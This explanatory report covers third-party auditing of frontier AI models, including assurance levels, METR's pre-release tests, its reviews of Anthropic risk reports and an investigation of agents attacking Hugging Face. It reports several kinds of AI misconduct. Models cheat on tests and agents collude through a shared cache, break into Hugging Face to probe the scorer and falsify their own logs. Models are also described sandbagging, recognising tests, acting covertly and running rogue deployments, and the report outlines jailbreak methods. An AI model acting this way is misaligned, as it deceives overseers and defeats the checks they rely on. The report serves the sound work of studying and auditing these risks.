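# Third-party auditing of frontier AI models: who can do it, and why national capacity and leverage matter

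## What a third-party audit of an AI model is

In a third-party audit of an AI model, a body outside the company that built the model examines whether the model and the company's handling of it are as safe as the company says. The debate about these audits concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A small number of developers train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments and customers want to know whether such a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or could act against its users' instructions, but they have mostly had to trust the developer's answer.

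Third-party auditing of AI models is a young practice. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, launched that July, according to its *Publications* page. The headline of Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) fairly summarizes the situation in February 2024. Later that year many leading companies signed commitments to support outside testing, announced at a summit in Seoul, and in 2025 the European Union's Code of Practice named situations in which developers must obtain an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits.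 By July, Anthropic's safety framework contained commitments to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That summer the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a wave of admissions about similar episodes followed. More than 100 signatories backed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a company for an extended period. Later that month six American companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. In December they agreed to hire one by the 31st of that month.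 The auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model by training a very large neural network, first on an enormous amount of text and other data, then in further rounds that teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular moments in training. Staff often use the model inside the company well before anyone outside can. For release, the developer builds a system around the model, with standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model may use, and monitoring of accounts. The filters, the monitoring and the training to refuse are examples of safeguards, measures that stop the model from giving harmful help or taking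 harmful actions.

By release day, there is rarely just one system to examine. A developer may hold several checkpoints, variants for particular customers, a "helpful-only" version with little or no training to refuse, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The released system also keeps changing. A looser filter or a new tool can change what users can do even if the underlying model stays the same. Testing before release, known as pre-deployment testing, catches problems when they are easiest to fix, but its results can go out of date within weeks.

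Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards. But the company judging whether a model is safe enough also loses money and market position if it delays the release. Fortune (2026) summed up Brundage's complaint as companies grading their own homework. People who have worked on a system together also tend to share assumptions about it, which is a problem even when the developer is scrupulous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cites fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise as reasons for outside assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) grants that internal audits improve quality, but notes that outsiders do not regard them as credible.

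Outside testers know less about a model than its developer does. At the end of 2025, most independent testers had the same access as any paying user, and even those with more access usually had only days or a few weeks to do their work. An audit tries to give people who are independent of the company's interests the information an insider has.

### Who counts as a third party

The vocabulary comes from older kinds of auditing, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines it in the usual way. In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor is the other side of a contract, such as a public body checking a product it is buying, or a firm that the buyer has hired. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, and it usually works to an existing standard.

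Others count an auditor as a third party only if the developer has not hired it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes an auditor under contract to the developer as a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the audited company has not hired. Under either of these stricter definitions, the auditors that the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire would not be third parties.

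Most recent policy uses the looser definition, under which a developer may pay its auditor, but the payment creates a conflict of interest that must be managed. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, for instance, asks that no frontier developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, that the evaluator have no other significant business with frontier developers, and that no reward depend on its findings. This report also uses the looser definition, because almost nothing now called third-party auditing would meet the stricter one.

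### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification, review, certification

People use "test", "evaluate", "verify" and "audit" almost interchangeably, and a good deal of confusion follows. The activities answer different questions.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. The evaluator typically gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. A standard set is called a benchmark. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure results mean much outside the particular settings of the test.

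Red-teaming tests whether someone can deliberately make the system misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes writing "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past safety training), wearing down the model's refusals over a long conversation, and rephrasing a forbidden request to disguise it. Ordinary evaluation can follow a fixed list, but a good red team also tries attacks that aren't on its list.

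Verification is a narrower check of whether one specific statement is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training or its claim that it tested the version it released. In a document review, the reviewer checks whether the developer's reasoning is coherent, from the test results to the decision to release, and may never use the model. The documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, so a reviewer who relies on them alone cannot tell whether the safeguards work in practice.

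*Conformity assessment*, a page by the international standards body ISO, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Certification therefore needs requirements precise enough to check. In 2024, the global technology chief of the accounting firm EY told Axios that he did not know technically how the firm would do an audit that served as a certifying mark. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still reported a lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities.

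### The definition of a frontier AI audit

The idea of auditing AI developers goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which proposed giving outside auditors privileged and secure access to private information so they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The paper acknowledged that nobody had yet established the techniques for doing this.

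The fullest current definition of frontier AI auditing dates from January 2026. Brundage and more than 30 researchers and governance experts published it alongside the launch of AVERI, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported. They define auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information.

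An auditor needs to judge a developer against a standard as well as verify its claims, because a developer could pass verification alone by claiming little. For example, if a company says only that it thought about safety before release, the claim is easy to confirm but uninformative. The standard could be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. The auditor also needs non-public information, because some of the riskiest systems may never reach the public and developers legitimately withhold certain details that would help attackers.

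The definition covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and co-authors worry that an auditor could assess one part of a system correctly and still miss the danger. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled while a less guarded model runs inside the company. The public interface might be secure while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model with no safeguards at all. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still supply pieces of the answer across several innocent-looking ones. They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as its models.

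### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much confidence they justify, and readers can't tell how much from the word "audited" alone. Brundage and co-authors therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale measures how far one can trust the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. For example, a thorough audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

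AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system. The auditor works mainly through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, but can also compare several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The developer supplies some internal documents and makes key staff available for interview. The auditor largely accepts the company's other statements without checking them. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, or an obvious mismatch between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take unusual skill to elicit, systems the company has not mentioned, and any deliberate concealment. Brundage and co-authors admit that some other professions would not call this an audit.

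At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor starts with the company's documents but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It has "grey-box" access, meaning a partial view of the model's inner workings. It can remove every safeguard, read the full safety case (the developer's structured argument that a system is safe), inspect samples of training logs, and interview staff from several departments. It re-runs a sample of the company's tests to check whether the company reported them honestly, and uses a technical comparison to check whether the model under examination is the one customers use. An audit at this level should reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

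AAL-3, high assurance, largely drops the assumption that the company is honest. The auditor has "white-box" access, which includes the weights, the architecture and the training data, and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditor also uses detailed accounts of computing power to find training runs that the company failed to disclose. The audited company cannot fund the audit. These measures should defeat most concealment, but the auditor still relies on the monitoring equipment working as intended, and on at least one auditor in the team being honest and competent. A party convinced that the company would exploit any opening would not rely heavily on the result.

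AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant for that party. It is designed for cases where a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, computing hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what it has been running, and logs show any tampering. Brundage and co-authors call this "treaty-grade" because they have arms control in mind, and they suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A company could still defeat it with evasion techniques that its designers had not thought of.

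| Level | Length | Rough cost | When the proposers thought it feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

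The costs are loose estimates, as the scale's proposers acknowledge. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which is modest compared with the full scale. They judged that auditing in the full sense they define did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a few exercises had reached AAL-1. In one of these, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

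Access has widened since. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, and they can talk to the engineers responsible. That access goes beyond AAL-1. But each assessor examines a defined subject, such as whether a model could covertly work against its developer, and none is tasked with reaching a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole, so it would be premature to call the arrangement an AAL-2 audit.

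### One claim under four examinations

A developer might claim that its model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI made a similar claim in January 2024, when it published a paper on whether its models raised the risk of such weapons and concluded, in Axios's paraphrase, "not really". Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, called the paper misleading and noted that company white papers are not peer reviewed.

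The claim may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep users from reaching it, and it matters which one the developer intends. The Frontier Model Forum says its members assess capability first and then, if a model crosses a danger threshold, assess how well the safeguards work. "Meaningful" also needs a baseline, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook.

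A benchmark run gives evidence about a model's ability, but both low and high scores are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, the result establishes only that this version, prompted in this way, did badly on these questions. The model may not know the answers, it may be refusing to give them, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers want a helpful-only version because of the possibility of refusals. If a model does well on questions about pathogens, the questions may have measured general microbiology and left out the practical steps at which a would-be weapon maker gets stuck, so someone with the right expertise has to check that the questions correspond to those steps.

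A red-team exercise tests a model's safeguards, and a successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. A tester who extracts working instructions from the protected system disproves the claim that the safeguards hold, whatever the benchmark showed, while a team that tries for two weeks and fails shows only that it could not break them in that time. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially and leaves the harmful ability within reach, and that attackers may discover the most dangerous methods only after release.

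In a document review, the reviewer tests the developer's argument by asking what evidence supports the claim, what it assumes about the attacker, and under what conditions it would stop being true. Two mistakes to look for are treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, and assuming that attackers will not try simple tricks. A reviewer can show that a conclusion does not follow from the developer's own evidence, but cannot tell from the documents whether a filter they describe is currently switched on.

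An audit combines these findings and addresses questions that none of them covers: whether the developer tested the same version it released, whether selected customers have another version with fewer guardrails, whether somebody could steal the weights, and whether managers followed the company's own rule for deciding on release. At AAL-1, the auditor might report finding no evidence of meaningful help during three weeks with the system. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure in this case.

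Moving up the scale removes reasons to doubt the developer, but does not by itself improve the biology test. An auditor with full access will have better evidence that nobody cheated, but will still get the wrong answer if the protocol questions measure the wrong thing.

### Two hard cases

Sources disagree on whether an outside researcher who uses only an ordinary account to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions has conducted an audit. Such a researcher may be more independent than any auditor under contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* would include journalists and non-profits as third-party auditors, while *Outsider Oversight* says that such scrutiny has exposed serious weaknesses but is not conventionally called auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts journalists' pressure-testing among audit engagements in a broad sense,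 but requires formal access for the assurance audits it proposes.

By Brundage and co-authors' definition, the researcher has carried out an evaluation rather than an audit, because the work used only public information. This seems right, because public access is enough to refute a claim that safeguards hold but not to confirm it, since the researcher sees only one configuration of one product. The researcher is better placed than an auditor to test how a company detects misuse across accounts, because such tests work best when the company does not know who is testing, and an auditor with special treatment loses that anonymity.

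The other case is a government institute, such as AISI, that tests a model before release under a voluntary agreement. It has no commercial stake and receives material the public does not, sometimes including the model's written reasoning and internal documents. The definition does not require audits to be legally compelled, and Brundage and co-authors list government bodies among those that could carry them out. They also credit British and American government testing with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

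Such testing is an audit, though probably at AAL-1, if the institute checks the developer's stated conclusions, and the safeguards and decisions behind them, against some standard. If the institute only measures a model's hacking ability and hands over the result, it has performed a third-party evaluation with privileged access. Because the testing is voluntary, a developer may decline to share a document or a model, and the institute can say little about what it was not shown.

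### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum prefers the word "assessment", and its August 2025 report explicitly excludes wider auditing practice and regulatory compliance. The report describes three roles for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing the methods and reasoning. They can probe its robustness by applying their own methods, including red-teaming. They can also supplement the in-house team where it lacks expertise or staff, for instance by designing a biosecurity test. This third role is closer to consultancy than to checking, and the Forum acknowledges that it is less about evaluating the developer's claims.

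The developer stays in charge throughout. It engages assessors "where appropriate", decides when and how deep an assessment would be most useful, and shares only the information the task requires. Brundage and co-authors instead start with access deep enough to satisfy a sceptic, then ask how to keep it secure.

The Forum has decent reasons for caution. Its report notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Repeating a full set of tests takes a great deal of time and computing power, and even an exact repeat may give different numbers, because a frontier model does not always answer the same question the same way. In-house teams also know their systems better than outside assessors can. But the report also says that when outsiders repeat a test, they can expose errors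 in how the developer ran it, a hidden bias in the scoring method, or a result that changes with small changes in wording.

An assessment on those terms may be enough for a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but it may not be enough for a government that doubts whether the developer has disclosed everything, because the developer chose the assessor, the timing and the documents. The Frontier Model Forum had listed no newer report on third-party assessment by the end of July 2026, so its published account predates the embedded arrangements that OpenAI, one of the companies behind the Forum, agreed to that autumn.

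## How auditors test a model and check a developer's reasoning

METR's published accounts of its 2026 work show what an auditor does from day to day. It tested models shortly before their release, reviewed a developer's written arguments that its risks were acceptable, and sent staff to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing a model before release

METR published a summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails. The testers could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

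METR's main measure of a model's ability is the time horizon. METR starts with a set of tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a person. The model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon means the model has even odds of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, however long the model runs. The current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 are estimated to take a person at least eight hours, according to METR (2026).

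METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

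| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but a model may take a shortcut it did not need. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

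It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. These conclusions may well have been correct, but they rested partly on the developer's own numbers.

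METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and OpenAI had told METR, so METR reasoned that the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that this reassurance took up much of a brief summary. But METR also pointed out that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might simply have learned to hide its misbehavior, and that an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

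About two weeks later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to the prototype, which it never intended to release. METR's test had covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, so even a perfect test of that model would have missed the more dangerous one.

In September METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reported that METR found moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1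 rather than a sudden jump. On long tasks, the model still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and METR thought it unlikely to automate AI research fully.

METR stated that it had not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model was far from substituting for its researchers, that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The statement about external testing is accurate, but the testing is weak support, because ten days with one model can show how it performs on five tasks but very little about how fast a company is moving.

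### Reviewing a developer's written case

In periodic risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. A model able to do research by itself could speed up dangerous science, including the development of even more capable AI. Anthropic's case was that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best.

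Anthropic's models had "saturated" most of its automated tests by scoring near the maximum, so those tests could no longer settle the matter. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took about two months. Anthropic shared a non-public supplement on 6 March, and METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then published the review in May. The reviewers picked out the main claims and graded each one on whether the reasoning supported it and whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly. They recorded separately whether they agreed with the claim, so METR could agree with a claim and still give its argument a poor grade.

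The survey was weak evidence. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, their answers would have been consistent with a 40% chance.

Five respondents had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only with people who gave alarming answers can shift a result in only one direction. One of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's title also named the danger level it concerned, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

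METR's more serious objection was that AI might speed up progress enormously without fully automating research, while Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, most of the danger Anthropic described could still arise. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would provide an early warning for fields such as biology.

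METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. METR's own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Months of public use are good evidence, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

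METR expected Anthropic to make small corrections, clarifying that one survey respondent had not directly answered the main question and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. On that basis, METR withdrew two issues but kept its larger objections.

By August Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) This threshold at least addresses acceleration, which METR had said was missing from the February argument. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is'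 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report in the autumn, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Anthropic had said those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR found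 it plausible that they already had.

During the 11 weeks, the researchers gathered evidence that they could not have obtained by testing models through an API. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and figures on algorithmic efficiency, and conducted about 15 staff interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

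According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress, but such a wide gap between the two is a good reason not to base a safety case on a staff survey.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders have less evidence for judging those conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

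### A pilot across four developers

When auditors review one company's report, they start from the questions the company chose to answer. In February and March 2026, METR instead set the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. It examined the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally, and planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product launches.

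Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

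METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change considerably within months.

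METR said that the pilot did not provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth developer took part and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes that METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April about how they use AI tools at work. The sample was far larger than Anthropic's 16, but a larger sample does not fix the problem METR had raised in its review, that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their own work. In separate exercises in March and October, METR staff stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents and reported new vulnerabilities in both.

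### Investigating an incident

After the Hugging Face attack in July, outside investigators could examine actual misconduct. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Fortune (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

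The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

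Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, where some noticed traces of the others. They began using its cache as a message board, and roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined.

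Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way, so they did not just submit the flags. Hundreds of agents then tried to make a fake break-in look genuine. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators believe their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the stolen flags would have passed.

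This account traces the break-in to the broken tasks, the shared cache and the agents' false belief about the scorer, each of which a developer can address. The agents had also researched how to alter their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified commands. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but an auditor can no longer assume that a log accurately records what an agent did.

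The repeat visits improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back to clarify how it had assembled the data and to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that directed much of the work. They had taken it for a stage of a project.

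Even so, three people could not read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered more than a thousand. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data also lacked some of the agents' communication.

The inquiry explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains why OpenAI's training produced it. METR says investigators would need to search the training data for similar incidents to find out why. The Decoder reports that METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The investigators could do neither because they had only six days on site and training was out of scope.

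### What can invalidate a result

ExploitGym was a safety test that failed in two common ways. Some of its tasks were impossible, and the agents targeted the scorer instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the attack, listed both among the hazards evaluators should check for every time. Some of these hazards make a model look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so an auditor cannot correct for them just by being cautious.

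Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, and it depends heavily on the harness, the surrounding software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. It also depends on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. When the UK's AISI raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget tested. A score obtained under such conditions is a lower bound on what the model can do.

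OpenAI advises evaluators to choose a harness that fits the claim they are testing. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly build. To compare two models, they should keep the setup and budget the same for both. To test safeguards, they should match the setup to what an attacker would use. For example, AISI's red team built a custom harness for GPT-5.5 that applied one jailbreak across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including in long conversations.

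The advice is sound, though OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own product. An auditor has equally good reason to test the model in Codex, since customers use it too, and in a harness the developer did not design.

Reward hacking, OpenAI's term for exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer, usually makes a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating. Auditors now read samples of transcripts and report how much the result depends on the attempts they disqualify. This works when the cheating is moderate. In the later, extreme case of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found plenty of cheating but still could not determine how capable the model was.

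If a test's questions or answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Evaluators prefer private or newly written tasks to avoid this problem, called contamination. But a model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and used the answer key. New questions protect against this only if the model cannot reach the answers.

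Sandbagging is harder to detect. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for it in a scenario that gave the model a motive to do badly, because high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read its reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, that the model suspected a test of its alignment. GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

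That ambiguity affects far more than sandbagging. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Oxford, collects evidence that models often recognise tests and change their behaviour as a result. Anthropic used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% in real conversations.

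Models mention that they suspect a test less often than this. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The figures come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an auditor who reads only the written reasoning will miss many cases. OpenAI and Apollo also found direct evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, it acted covertly more often.

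Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem with the evaluation differential, which is the rate at which a model shows some behaviour in settings that look like tests minus the rate in settings that look like ordinary use. They prove that no average score can reveal it. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test and never in ordinary use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. An evaluator who draws equally on the two settings and reports only the average gives both models a score of one half, although the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. More runs do not help, so the evaluator has to measure the two settings separately.

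Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real use. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25%, well above the claimed limit even though the model passed the test. The 20 points are an assumption made for illustration, and the real number is hard to estimate.

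When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR recommended deeper study of test awareness, and admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its risk report that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

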